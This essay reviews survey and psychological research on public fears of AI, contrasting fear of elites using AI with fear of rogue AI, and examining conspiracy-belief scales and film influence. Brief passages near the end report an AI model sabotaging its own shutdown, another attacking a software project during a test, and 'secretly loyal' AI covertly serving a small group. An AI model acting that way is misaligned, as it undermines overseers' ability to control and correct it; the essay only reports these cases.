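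This divide seems fairly new, or at least seems to depend on the question. In the Wisconsin survey of October 2025, 49 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans saw AI as very or extremely risky for society. In late May and early June, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC's figures in September were 76 and 54 percent. President Trump has resisted calls to slow down, and only 31 percent of Americans approve of his handling of AI, so some Democrats may be judging him as well as the technology.

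The parties don't appear to split the way Marta and Joe do, since the left was more worried about both machines and inequality in two polls. In Politico's poll, 70 percent of Harris voters and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance of AI destroying humanity. In Pew's, 60 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans said AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

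Whether young or old people are more worried depends on what pollsters ask. Young adults are the most negative about AI's overall effect. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47 percent of people under 30 expected it to harm the country, compared with 30 percent of those aged 65 and over. But in the Economist/YouGov poll of May, people aged 65 and over were the most likely to say that AI is moving too fast, at 79 percent. In Quinnipiac's March poll, similar shares of Generation Z (78 percent) and baby boomers (82 percent) were at least somewhat concerned about AI.

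Worry about jobs probably explains part of young people's pessimism. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81 percent of Generation Z expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 57 percent of people born before 1946. Gallup found that only 20 percent of adults under 30 trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 30 percent a year earlier. But young people are not closer to Marta's view on every question. In the May poll, 45 percent of them thought it at least somewhat likely that AI's economic gains would benefit everyone, a larger share than among older adults.

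Education makes little difference to general worry about AI. In March, 39 percent of people with a four-year degree and 38 percent of those without one told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned. The Wisconsin survey likewise found almost no difference by education in how risky people thought AI was for society. But 62 percent of graduates told Pew that AI would increase inequality between countries, compared with 46 percent of people with less education. This could mean that education makes people more attentive to who benefits, but it is a single question about countries, and people with less education may have chosen "not sure" more often.

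People who say they know more about AI tend to worry more about it, while people who use it more tend to worry less. In a Quinnipiac poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. But in Annenberg's summer survey, only 29 percent of heavy users expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54 percent of people who had not used it in the past month. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike it may avoid it. AI experts are more optimistic than the public, at least about work. In a 2024 Pew study that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites, 73 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23 percent of the American public.

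### Other countries

Americans have unusually little trust in their government to regulate AI. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025, and Stanford HAI reports that 54 percent across those countries trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The United States came last at 31 percent, just below Japan at 32, while Great Britain was at 39 and Singapore at 81. Wording also affects the answers. When Pew asked Americans that spring whether they trusted the government to regulate AI effectively, 44 percent did and 47 percent did not.

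Nervousness about AI is common almost everywhere, but in other countries it more often goes together with hope. Across the Ipsos countries, 52 percent of people said that products and services using AI made them nervous, and 59 percent said that these had more benefits than drawbacks, so at least 11 percent must have said both. Indonesians and Chinese people were among the most excited, and fewer than half of them were nervous. North Americans and Europeans were generally more nervous and less excited. Across all the countries, 48 percent trusted companies that use AI to keep their personal data safe.

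The trend resembles Gallup's. The share of people worldwide who were nervous about AI jumped from 39 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, and was still 52 percent in 2025. Ipsos has changed which countries it surveys, so the size of the jump is uncertain. Nervousness has since changed sharply in some countries, notably India, where it rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025.

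Two-thirds of Americans and Canadians expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, while more than 60 percent of people in India, Mexico, Nigeria, South Korea, Japan and the United Arab Emirates expected the opposite. People who expect AI to create work have less reason to fear that owners will no longer need them, so Marta's argument about bargaining power would probably meet more resistance in those six countries. It is harder to guess how people there would respond to Joe's argument, because Ipsos asked about nervousness over products and services, which could include worry about a faulty chatbot as well as fear of a machine that nobody can switch off.

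## What people say about AI in their own words

In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 73 percent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but some of them may never have thought about that threat before the interviewer asked. Open-ended questions are a better way to find out whether people already have Marta's or Joe's picture of AI in mind.

In a large study, *From tools to thieves*, Myra Cheng, Angela Lee and colleagues asked 12,933 Americans for "the best metaphor for how AI works". They recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like" and gave a reason. About 1,000 answered each month between May 2023 and August 2024, except in four months when technical problems stopped the survey. The researchers removed 276 answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's, which left 11,790 metaphors.

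### Twenty metaphors for AI

Software turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then grouped most of the answers into 50 clusters. Cheng and colleagues then merged clusters that expressed the same idea. For example, they combined answers about stringing ideas together with answers about a chef mixing ingredients, and called the result "synthesizer". This left 20 dominant metaphors, which cover 90 percent of the answers.

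People most often compared AI to a tool, a brain or a search engine, at about 10 percent each. Assistants and robots followed at 8 percent each. Seven of the 20 metaphors could fit one of the two pictures of a dangerous AI, though none fits perfectly.

| Metaphor | Share of answers | Picture it could fit | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | Elite-control | A scientific calculator, a car engine |
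| Future shaper | 5% | Elite-control, in some answers | A fad that helps companies misuse people's data |
| Thief | 0.5% | Elite-control | Something that copies people's work and was "created to steal jobs" |
| Robot | 8% | Self-interested AI | The Terminator, but also a machine without feelings |
| Lifeform | 2% | Self-interested AI | A plant, a tree of knowledge |
| Animal | 2% | Self-interested AI | A tame wolf, a dog learning tricks |
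| God | 1% | Self-interested AI | An all-knowing being without empathy |

Marta would agree that AI is a tool, but someone who compares it to a calculator hasn't said whether anyone uses it against other people. "Thief" is the answer closest to an accusation, and only 57 people chose it. Adding every "future shaper" answer, including the hopeful ones, brings the total to about 5 percent.

Robots, lifeforms, animals and gods together make up about 12 percent of the answers. That is a generous estimate of how many people share Joe's picture, because many who gave these answers meant something harmless, such as a dog learning tricks.

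The question probably kept both shares low, because someone explaining how AI works has little reason to mention who profits from it or whether it might rebel. For example, Marta could fear the insurance company's owners and still answer that AI is like a calculator.

### What the metaphors reveal about trust

Cheng and colleagues scored every metaphor for human-likeness, warmth and competence. For human-likeness, they had a language model estimate how likely "he", "she" and "it" were to replace "AI" in the sentence. The score is log((P(he) + P(she)) / P(it)), where P is the probability of each pronoun. "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher", so "AI is a teacher" scores above zero and counts as human-like. For warmth and competence, they measured whether each metaphor was closer in meaning to words people associate with that quality or to words people associate with its opposite.

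Over the period, human-likeness rose by 34 percent and warmth by 41 percent, while competence fell by 8 percent. More people compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and fewer compared it to a computer or a search engine. "Thief" was the only dominant metaphor that was cold on average.

The warmth scores are unreliable for single answers. The paper's examples of warm metaphors include "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief", while "Like an imaginary friend" counts as cold. Such errors may partly cancel out across thousands of answers, but the scores still measure word associations rather than people's feelings, which can be mixed, as when one participant called AI a friend "you never had, but maybe never wanted".

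The researchers also asked participants how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. They tested how well they could predict these answers from each person's metaphor, its three scores, the date, and the person's age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI. The predictions had an r² of 0.21 for trust and 0.18 for willingness to use AI, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average for everybody and 1 is perfect.

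For example, suppose that guessing the average trust score for everybody gives a typical error of 10 points. With an r² of 0.21, the typical error falls to 10 × √(1 − 0.21), or about 8.9 points. Most of that small improvement comes from the date, the personal details and AI use, which alone give an r² of 0.12 and cut the error to about 9.4 points. Adding the metaphors and their scores removes only another half a point. A person's metaphor is therefore a weak guide to whether that person trusts AI, although Cheng and colleagues write that the metaphors "strongly predict" trust.

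People who called AI a thief trusted it less, but people who called it a god trusted it more, so seeing AI as a superior being is different from fearing it. Groups with different levels of trust can also favor the same metaphor. Women and non-binary people were more likely than men to choose "genie" and trusted AI less, while non-white participants were more likely than white participants to choose it and trusted AI more.

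### Fears that people name themselves

Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, asked 330 Americans directly about their fears of AI. The sample resembled the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and politics. Participants first described AI as they would to a friend. The largest group, 40 percent, described a system that finds patterns and makes predictions. Another 23 percent described what the researchers call a "disruptive agent", a force that changes jobs and society but need not have aims of its own.

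Participants then wrote their own fears and hopes before reading what 100 prominent people in AI had said. The researchers counted 144 mentions of lost jobs, 66 of irresponsible use, 55 of misinformation, 49 of AI becoming uncontrollable and 19 of AI gaining consciousness. At most 15 percent of participants therefore raised loss of control, and at most 21 percent raised either that or consciousness, though not all of these participants necessarily shared Joe's picture.

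It is harder to count how many people share Marta's picture of AI, because the researchers sorted the answers by type of harm and not by who was to blame. Some people who feared for jobs did blame employers. One expected companies to prefer AI because they wouldn't have to pay for its health insurance or time off. The "irresponsible use" category includes exploitation by corporations and governments, but also crime and energy consumption.

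Concentrated power did not form a theme of its own in participants' open answers, but they took it more seriously once somebody else had raised it. In a later part of the study, they saw pairs drawn from 40 of the prominent figures' hopes and fears, and chose which one of each pair they would rather spend money on. Preventing AI from destroying humanity came 6th, and preventing AI from putting power in a few hands came 9th. Each item appeared in only about 165 comparisons, so the difference between 6th and 9th could easily be due to chance.

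Moreira and colleagues conclude that the public fears losing control of AI, while prominent figures call for regulation, seemingly to distract from their own interest in making money. The evidence for this is thin. The public mentioned jobs almost three times as often as loss of control, and jobs were also the most common theme among the prominent figures. Those figures' views came from *Time* magazine interviews, which cannot show whether they had a hidden motive.

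More recent answers come closer to Marta's view. For *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026), the polling company Change Research asked 1,741 American voters in February 2026 to describe how AI would change things over the next five years. Roughly one in five of those who answered mentioned AI replacing workers, automating jobs or making its owners richer. The company does not say how many mentioned the owners. One young man predicted fewer jobs and "higher profits for capitalists that they are unlikely to share", which is most of Marta's argument. Other common themes were misinformation and the loss of human skills. AI takeover was not among the main themes.

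Some voters also complained that technology companies were forcing AI on them. One woman said she used only the automatic AI features that companies had "foisted on me", and had changed her search engine and email provider to avoid them. Her complaint is about power, but she could make it without believing that the companies profit from harming her. Change Research found such complaints across age groups and parties but gives no figure for them. The complaints suggest that the FrameWorks interviews from before ChatGPT, in which people rarely blamed companies, are at least partly out of date.

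Only a minority of people describe AI as a tool of elites or as a self-interested agent when nobody suggests those ideas. Even when researchers ask people what they fear about AI, no more than about one in five mention it escaping control or becoming conscious. A similar share of voters mention lost jobs or owners getting richer, and only some of those voters blame the owners. Yet when polled, about three-quarters of Americans say they are concerned about human survival, and about as many say they distrust the leaders of AI companies. These poll answers may still be sincere, because counting only unprompted mentions tends to understate how many people hold a view.

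### How much risk counts with the public

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts to rate predictions about AI in ten years' time. Each person saw 15 of 71 predictions. For each one, they rated how likely it was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it would be, and how good or bad it would be overall. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to 100, and estimated how people's overall verdicts depended on risk and benefit:

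- Public: verdict = −4 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit
- Experts: verdict = −10 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit

Among members of the public who see the same benefits in AI, a person who rates its risk 20 points higher typically gives it an overall rating about 7 points lower. Among experts, the difference is about 4 points. Perceived risk therefore affects the public's overall rating nearly twice as much as it affects experts', although perceived benefits matter more than risk in both groups. Experts may be less troubled by risk because they understand AI better, or because they work on it and have more to gain from it.

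Several of the predictions resemble the two pictures, so the study also shows how likely people thought each one was.

| Prediction: in ten years, AI … | Likelihood according to the public | Likelihood according to experts |
|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 91 |
| is influenced by an elite | 28 | 52 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | −24 |
| considers humans as a threat | −12 | −47 |
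| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 |

Experts thought that elite influence was likely and loss of control unlikely, which puts them closer to Marta than to Joe. The public thought both were likely. The 10-point difference between the public's two ratings could be due to chance, since only about 230 people rated each prediction. Only about 25 experts rated each one, but experts and the public are so far apart on loss of control that chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Marta would go further than the statement about an elite, which does not mention harm to anyone else.

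The public judged ordinary criminals more harshly overall than either an elite or a rogue machine. Misuse by criminals received −66, the lowest score of all 71 predictions. The destruction of humanity received −43, almost the same as AI making people lonely. Few people can really think loneliness is as bad as extinction, so participants were probably reacting quickly to short phrases. The scores are therefore better evidence of general unease than of considered judgement.

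### Why people can like AI and worry about it

Most people in Cheng's study described AI with warm metaphors, yet in 2023, when the study began, 40 percent of Americans told Gallup that AI did more harm than good. A change in public mood over time therefore cannot fully explain the contrast.

People have different things in mind when they answer survey questions about AI. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes a survey of 500 American adults on 30 October 2025. It asked whether they agreed with a statement from an Ipsos poll that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Half agreed and 20 percent disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing. Most had thought of ChatGPT or similar tools, and of whether AI helped them personally. Only 36 percent had considered effects on society, such as lost jobs, surveillance or profits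 going to large companies.

Of the people who had thought only about effects on individuals, 62 percent agreed that the benefits were greater and 10 percent disagreed. Among those who had also considered society, 31 percent agreed and 39 percent disagreed. Second Raven claims that what people had in mind determined their answers "entirely", which goes too far, since nearly a third of those who considered society still agreed. The interviewer also asked for reasons only after people had answered, so those who disliked AI may have mentioned social harms to justify their answer.

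Even so, the survey helps to explain the contrast. When asked how AI works, people think of a product they use, but when asked about human survival or company leaders, they think about society. Change Research's respondents also judged the product less harshly than its maker. ChatGPT was viewed favourably by 23 percent and unfavourably by 34 percent, compared with 15 and 46 percent for OpenAI.

People are also more pessimistic about the future than about the present. Among Change Research's respondents who said AI had already changed their lives, 37 percent called the change mostly negative and 33 percent mostly positive. Among those who expected AI to change their lives within five years, 43 percent expected the change to be mostly negative and 25 percent mostly positive.

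People's opinions also depend on the kind of AI. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis in which the German researchers found that the 71 predictions fell into two main groups. The public generally approved of AI that supports people, for example by monitoring their health, but saw a severe threat in AI that acts on its own in politics or war. People who call AI an assistant may be thinking of the first kind, while those who worry about human survival may be thinking of the second.

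Most of this evidence dates from when people knew AI mainly as a chatbot. *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026), the journal version of the German study, uses data from early 2023, as Petrova notes. Cheng and colleagues stopped collecting metaphors in August 2024, and Second Raven conducted its interviews in October 2025. Even Change Research's survey came before the Mythos 5 incident and the public warnings about rogue agents later in 2026. None of these studies can show whether such events have made people more likely to think of a rogue machine or a greedy owner without prompting. Researchers could find out by repeating Cheng's question, since the original answers and the code for analysing them are public.

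## When suspicion of AI becomes conspiracy belief

Marta thinks the insurance company's owners replaced her with an AI system to save money. They would probably not deny it, and might even boast of the savings to shareholders. If she thought they had secretly agreed with the government to spy on callers through the new system, she would hold a conspiracy belief, the belief that a group secretly plots to harm others for its own benefit. The elite-control view does not require secrecy, because owners can openly use AI for their own gain.

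The difference between suspicion of AI and conspiracy belief can be small. Some critics suspect that AI executives warn of extinction to raise the value of their companies. An executive could do that alone, as ordinary salesmanship, but a critic who thinks the executives agreed on the story is alleging a plot. Other beliefs are much easier to classify as conspiracy beliefs. Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes Towards AI*, mention the idea that COVID-19 vaccines are really injections of tiny chips for a worldwide surveillance system.

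Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025), in *Suspicious of AI?*, divide conspiracy theories about AI into two types. In one, powerful people use AI for malicious goals such as tracking citizens. In the other, AI itself may eventually control humanity. These theories resemble Marta's and Joe's fears but add a plot.

### Scepticism and conspiracy mentality

Some plots are real. Imhoff and Bertlich (2024), in *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?*, give the example of American political activists in the 1960s who suspected that their government was infiltrating their movements. Documents stolen from an FBI office later proved them right. Imhoff and Bertlich therefore prefer a definition of conspiracy theories that covers both true and false ones.

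Psychologists also measure conspiracy mentality, a person's general readiness to explain events by secret plots. Stojanov and Halberstadt (2019), in *The Conspiracy Mentality Scale*, expected their questionnaire to have one factor, a group of statements that people tend to answer alike, but found a second, which they call rational scepticism. *Leave the world(view) behind, but keep the words*, which used an Italian version of their scale, gives examples of both. A sceptic agrees that "many things happen without the public's knowledge", while a person with a conspiracy mentality agrees that only a secret, powerful group knows the truth and misleads everybody else. In that study, and in *Political orientation, conspiracy mentality, and climate misinformation exposure and belief*, two factors fit people's answers better than one.

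Stein and colleagues asked 298 Americans, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, how they felt about AI. They also measured conspiracy mentality by asking how far people agreed with five statements about secrecy and hidden power. People with a stronger conspiracy mentality were slightly more negative about AI. Among people of similar age, gender and personality, someone one standard deviation above the average in conspiracy mentality rated AI about 0.18 points lower on a five-point scale than someone at the average. Conspiracy mentality accounted for 4 percent of the variation in attitudes.

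Even this small link may partly reflect ordinary scepticism. One of the five statements, that many very important things happen "which the public is never informed about", is almost the same as the sceptic's statement above. Bruder, Haffke and colleagues, who wrote the five statements, asked thousands of volunteers to rate how likely each was to be true, from 0 to 10 (*Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures*, 2013). English-speaking respondents gave the statement about the uninformed public an average of 8.

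Respondents gave only 3.9 to the statement that government agencies closely monitor all citizens. Bruder and colleagues published that figure in April 2013, weeks before Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, an American programme that secretly monitored electronic communications. The statement was still an exaggeration, but the exposure of PRISM made people who had taken it seriously look less foolish.

### Autonomy, loyalty and perceived threat

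Zhao and colleagues first surveyed 300 Americans to find out which features of AI make people suspect a conspiracy. People who thought that AI could operate without human help were more likely to believe in conspiracies (a correlation of .32), and people who thought that AI's interests matched those of humans were less likely to (−.19). Conspiracy belief was not reliably related to thinking that AI was intelligent or that its decisions were easy to understand.

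In three experiments, they then described an invented AI product to randomly assigned groups. They varied its autonomy, meaning whether it could work without instructions or information from users, and whether it served the users' interests or those of the company behind it. They call this second property "interdependence", but it is closer to loyalty and has nothing to do with how much the AI depends on people. Joe worries about autonomy, while Marta would ask whose interests the AI serves.

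The two products were ShopWise, which recommended purchases in a shopping app, and ChatBanker, which answered questions in a banking app. Participants then rated claims such as that governments or companies gather people's data through ShopWise to control society. The table gives their average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Serves users | Serves the company |
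|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShopWise, 400 Americans | 2.83 | 3.74 | 2.97 | 3.61 |
| ChatBanker, 400 Americans | 2.59 | 3.13 | 2.60 | 3.10 |
| ShopWise, 400 Americans and 397 Chinese people | 2.73 | 3.43 | 2.70 | 3.45 |

Both features raised suspicion every time, by 0.5 to 0.9 points. But every average stayed below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so even the more suspicious groups leaned towards disagreeing. Some of the increase may be sensible. A person who has just read that an app puts its developers' interests first has a reason to suspect it of collecting data, though not yet to think that anyone wants to control society.

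In the first ShopWise experiment, the two features affected each other. People who read that ShopWise served its developers rated its autonomy at 4.3, compared with 3.5 among those who read that it served users. This didn't happen with ChatBanker, but both features still raised suspicion there, so this effect cannot explain the whole result.

Zhao and colleagues think that such descriptions make AI seem dangerous to society, and that people who feel threatened look for somebody to blame. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In the first ShopWise experiment, perceived threat to society helped to explain the effect of autonomy but not reliably that of loyalty. The reverse was true with ChatBanker, and in the last experiment perceived threat helped to explain both effects.

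In the pooled data, the links from autonomy and loyalty through perceived threat were both statistically significant. The published table of pooled results gives these links the opposite signs from the separate studies, apparently because its labels for autonomy and loyalty are swapped. If so, perceived threat accounts for about a third of the effect of autonomy and three-fifths of the effect of loyalty. However, participants reported the threat and their suspicions in the same session, so believing in a plot may have made them feel threatened, rather than the reverse.

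When the researchers considered both kinds of threat together in the initial survey, seeing AI as a threat to society mattered, but seeing it as a threat to oneself did not. Participants also rated AI a greater threat to society (2.8 out of 7) than to themselves (1.9). The Wisconsin survey likewise found that Americans consider AI riskier for society than for themselves.

### The United States and China

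American participants believed in the plots more than Chinese participants did. Zhao and colleagues had also predicted that autonomy would raise suspicion more in the United States, because Americans worry more about privacy, but they found no reliable difference between the two countries in this effect.

ShopWise's loyalty affected suspicion more in China than in the United States. Whether it served its users or its developers accounted for 14 percent of the variation in suspicion among Chinese participants and only 1 percent among Americans. Culture may explain less of this difference than it seems to, because the description of ShopWise's loyalty made a stronger impression on Chinese participants. The description accounted for 65 percent of the variation in whether they thought ShopWise's interests matched its users', compared with 33 percent among Americans.

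In a further analysis, Zhao and colleagues found that Chinese participants were less concerned about privacy, which helped to explain why they were less suspicious. But they were also on average seven years younger than the Americans, and more of them had a university degree (about 92 percent, compared with 57 percent). Some Chinese participants may also have been reluctant to agree, in a survey, that a government might use an app to control society.

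### One belief or two

In their first survey, Zhao and colleagues used five statements in which people were the plotters, such as that governments and corporations use AI to monitor individuals constantly. In five others, AI was the plotter, as in "AI intentionally collects human information in order to monitor and control humanity". People who agreed with one kind of statement usually agreed with the other, with a correlation of .78.

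Zhao and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of statement measure a similar construct, and combined them into a single score. This score doesn't distinguish Marta's views from Joe's. If Marta answered 7 to all the statements about people and 1 to all those about AI, and Joe did the opposite, both would score 4, the same as someone with no opinion.

Such people must have been rare in this sample. Answers to the two kinds of statement had a correlation of .78. If they varied by about the same amount, this implies that about two-thirds of participants scored the two kinds within about a point of each other, after adjusting for any average difference between them.

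The plotter's identity still seems to have made some difference. Cronbach's alpha for all ten statements was .92, which implies that random halves of the statements would typically have correlated at about .92 / (2 − .92) = .85. Splitting them by plotter gave a slightly lower correlation.

Statistical tests also gave only weak support for the single factor. It scored .135 on a common measure of misfit, for which Bruder and colleagues treat values up to .08 as reasonable. The study of climate misinformation rejected a single factor for conspiracy mentality with almost the same score (.133), though that model also did worse on another measure. Zhao and colleagues do not say in their article whether two factors would have fitted better.

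The high correlation may have other causes too. Both statements above are about monitoring, so people who worry about surveillance would tend to agree with both, whoever they thought was behind the monitoring. People who dislike AI might agree with any negative statement about it.

People who suspect humans of plotting harm also tend to suspect AI agents, but this correlation does not show which suspicion they find more believable. When Quinnipiac made people choose between harm by humans and harm by AI agents, most chose one or the other, so they do not treat the two as the same danger.

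The experiments would provide good evidence for two separate beliefs if autonomy mainly made people suspect the AI and disloyalty mainly made them suspect its owners. Zhao and colleagues analysed only the combined score, but they have made their data public, so other researchers could check.

### The AI Conspiracy Beliefs Scale

Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Future*, developed a longer questionnaire in Turkish. They drew on conspiracy theories from social networks and on earlier studies of worries about AI to write 49 statements. After expert review and statistical tests, 30 remained, in five factors:

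- global control (8 statements)
- disinformation (5)
- human labour and human intelligence (7)
- arms rivalry and world peace (5)
- interpersonal relationships and social influence (5)

Two of their statements resemble the two pictures of a dangerous AI. One is that "AI systems will surpass human intelligence and eventually become capable of ruling humans". The other is that "a handful of humans will be the power behind an AI-controlled world order". An earlier version also had these people directing humanity in line with their own interests, but the researchers removed this motive, the part that matters most to Marta, on expert advice.

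Lin and colleagues do not say in the article which factor either statement belongs to, or whether both were kept in the final 30. Judging by their wording, both seem to belong under global control. The five factors sort the statements by what AI might damage, such as work, peace or relationships, rather than by who is to blame. The factors also overlap heavily. In the first analysis, the largest factor accounted for 42 percent of the variation in answers, and no other accounted for more than 8 percent. As in Zhao's survey, one general suspicion of AI seems to lie behind most of the answers.

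Lin and colleagues found that scores on their scale had a correlation of .51 with general conspiracy belief, which they measured with statements such as the claim that someone is concealing evidence of alien contact. Scores correlated more strongly with three kinds of anxiety about AI, from .56 to .65, and most strongly with anxiety about losing jobs. Squaring these correlations shows that the scale shares 26 percent of its variation with general conspiracy belief and 42 percent with anxiety about jobs. The scale may therefore measure fear of AI at least as much as a tendency to believe in plots.

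Participants averaged about 3.7 out of 5, so the typical respondent leaned towards agreeing with what the scale counts as conspiracy beliefs. Agreement was lowest on global control, at about 3.4, and was around 4 on relationships and on arms and peace. Graduates scored higher overall than people whose education ended at high school (3.75 against 3.51). That would be odd if the scale mainly measured gullibility, but the difference is small, and the two groups did not differ reliably on global control.

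These averages do not show how common such beliefs are. Lin and colleagues recruited 788 people in Türkiye through internet forums, Facebook and WhatsApp in May and June 2024. This was a convenience sample (people who were easy to reach), and more than half were university students. Suspicion also varies between countries. When Bruder and colleagues asked whether secret organisations greatly influence political decisions, people who answered in Turkish gave an average of 8.2 out of 10, and people who answered in English gave 6.5. Zhao and colleagues also used online volunteers. Their American participants averaged 3.2 out of 7 in the first survey, below the midpoint, but they responded to different statements from Lin's participants, so comparing the two results does not show whether Türkiye or the United States is more suspicious of AI.

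### Whether the label fits

Zhao and colleagues define a conspiracy theory as involving malicious groups "secretly plotting behind the scenes". None of their quoted statements about AI mentions secrecy, and neither do the two from Lin and colleagues. By contrast, one statement in the Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale, an established questionnaire on conspiracy belief in general, attributes all major world decisions to "a small, secret group of people" (quoted in *Evaluating the psychometric properties of the Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale*).

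| Statement about AI | Who acts | Similar claim made in public |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and corporations use AI to monitor individuals constantly (Zhao and colleagues) | People | Josh Hawley says that social media platforms record every click |
| A handful of humans will be behind an AI-controlled world order (Lin and colleagues) | People and AI | Bernie Sanders warns that a handful of billionaires will control the future |
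| AI will become capable of ruling humans (Lin and colleagues) | AI | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superhuman AI to escape human control |
| AI intentionally collects information to control humanity (Zhao and colleagues) | AI | None of the researchers or politicians above says that present AI does this |

Someone could agree with the first three statements after reading a newspaper. Moreira and colleagues found that prominent people in AI whose views were closest to the public's also worried that a powerful few would end up controlling AI. A survey respondent who expresses the same worry may be mistaken, but does not necessarily believe in a conspiracy.

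The last statement is different because it is about current AI acting with the intent to gain control. Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about systems that nobody has built yet. Even Claude Mythos 5, which attacked a real software project during a test, was apparently trying to finish its task.

Secrecy alone doesn't make a suspicion a conspiracy belief either, because some published warnings involve it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes "secretly loyal" AI systems, which would pretend to serve the law and society while "covertly advancing the interests of a small group". This warning about a possible conspiracy combines Marta's fear with Joe's. It describes something that people could do and inspectors could look for, without alleging that anyone has done it.

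Joe's fear can also resemble a conspiracy theory in how it deals with evidence. Nick Bostrom argues that a capable system might behave well for years because good behaviour serves its goal. Someone who accepts this can dismiss every reassuring result as a trick, just as a conspiracy theorist can treat missing evidence as a sign of a cover-up. But a reasonable person can fear AI and still respond to evidence. When clearer instructions stopped OpenAI's o3 model from sabotaging its own shutdown, such a person could accept that this case was weaker evidence than it had seemed.

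Zhao and Lin could reply that secrecy is implied, since a government that used an app to control society would not announce it. The correlation of .51 with general conspiracy belief also suggests that many people who agree with the AI statements believe in hidden plots, so we should not conclude that the scales measure only reasonable concern. But a high score alone does not distinguish a follower of the vaccine-chip theory from a careful reader of Bostrom.

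Experiments that Imhoff and Bertlich describe suggest how to tell suspicion from conspiracy belief. Researchers in Germany first had people rate invented plots for plausibility. One of the plots they rated more plausible was that a shadowy organisation called New Horizon uses advanced AI to manipulate public opinion and sway elections. A second group of people then said how far they believed each plot. Those who did worse on a test of analytical thinking were more likely to believe the implausible plots, but no more likely to believe the plausible ones.

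The plausible plots may have differed from the others in ways other than plausibility, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which they varied the evidence instead. Participants read several explanations of an event, one of which was a plot, and then received three rounds of new evidence. This evidence supported the plot for some participants and a different explanation for others. Belief in the plot was associated with a less rational style of thinking only when the evidence supported a different explanation.

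Researchers could ask people whether they suspect a company of using its AI chatbot to spy on customers, show them an independent inspection that found no spying, and ask again. A suspicious person might still distrust the company and want another inspection next year. Someone who became more certain of the spying because the inspectors found nothing would be much closer to what psychologists mean by a conspiracy believer.

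## Whether films and fiction cause the fear

The truck driver Ron Theusch brought up *The Terminator* when he told the Associated Press about his worries over AI. Someone who cites the film to explain a fear of machines may have got the fear from it. They may instead have other reasons for the fear, such as seeing 200 people lose their jobs, and mention the film as a quick way to say what they mean. Or they may always have been wary of machines, and so chose to watch the film and still remember it.

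Telling him that screenwriters invent killer robots to sell tickets might help if the film caused his fear, but it wouldn't address his actual reasons if he only borrowed the film's images to describe that fear. The media researcher Jenny Kitzinger argues that scientists ignore this second possibility and use science fiction as an alibi for dismissing public concern about new technology without discussing it, according to *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of the research.

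### How fiction could create fear or merely express it

Cultivation theory is the best-known argument that the media create such beliefs. Communication scholars George Gerbner and Larry Gross argued in 1976 that television repeats the same symbols so often that a huge and varied public comes to share them. *Optimus Primed* applies the theory to people's mental models of robots. Viewers remember who acted in a story, why, and with what result, and later use these memories to interpret real events. Each film in which a machine turns on its makers would strengthen the same model, so people who watch the most should be the most afraid.

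A single film might also be enough to cause the fear. Psychologists use the term "transportation" for being so absorbed in a story that you lose your distance from it. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which people who were more absorbed in a story were more likely to adopt beliefs that fitted it. On this account, how deeply someone is drawn into *The Terminator* matters more than how many such films they have seen.

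The sociologist William Gamson thought of media content as material that people use in conversation, alongside their own experience and what friends tell them. Kitzinger and Emma Hughes observed this in 20 British focus groups and 45 follow-up interviews about genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology. Participants often mentioned science fiction, but frequently as a joke or with irony, and more to illustrate a point than as a source of facts. If people treat films about AI this way, those who mention *The Terminator* are not necessarily more afraid than those who don't.

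People who already fear AI may be more likely to choose or remember frightening films about it. Heavy viewers would then be more afraid than other people even if the films had not changed anyone's mind.

### Surveys of viewers

Most surveys of science fiction viewers date from before 2023, when few people had used a chatbot and many knew AI mainly from films. If films ever strongly influenced opinion, the effect should have been visible then.

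The results conflict. Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee surveyed a random sample of 1,541 Americans in 2015 and found that people who watched more science fiction were moderately more afraid of robots and AI, after adjusting for demographic differences. But *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes*, from 2011, reported preliminary findings that people who had seen more robot films felt more positive about robots. Films with likeable robots, such as *Wall-E*, seemed to contribute to this.

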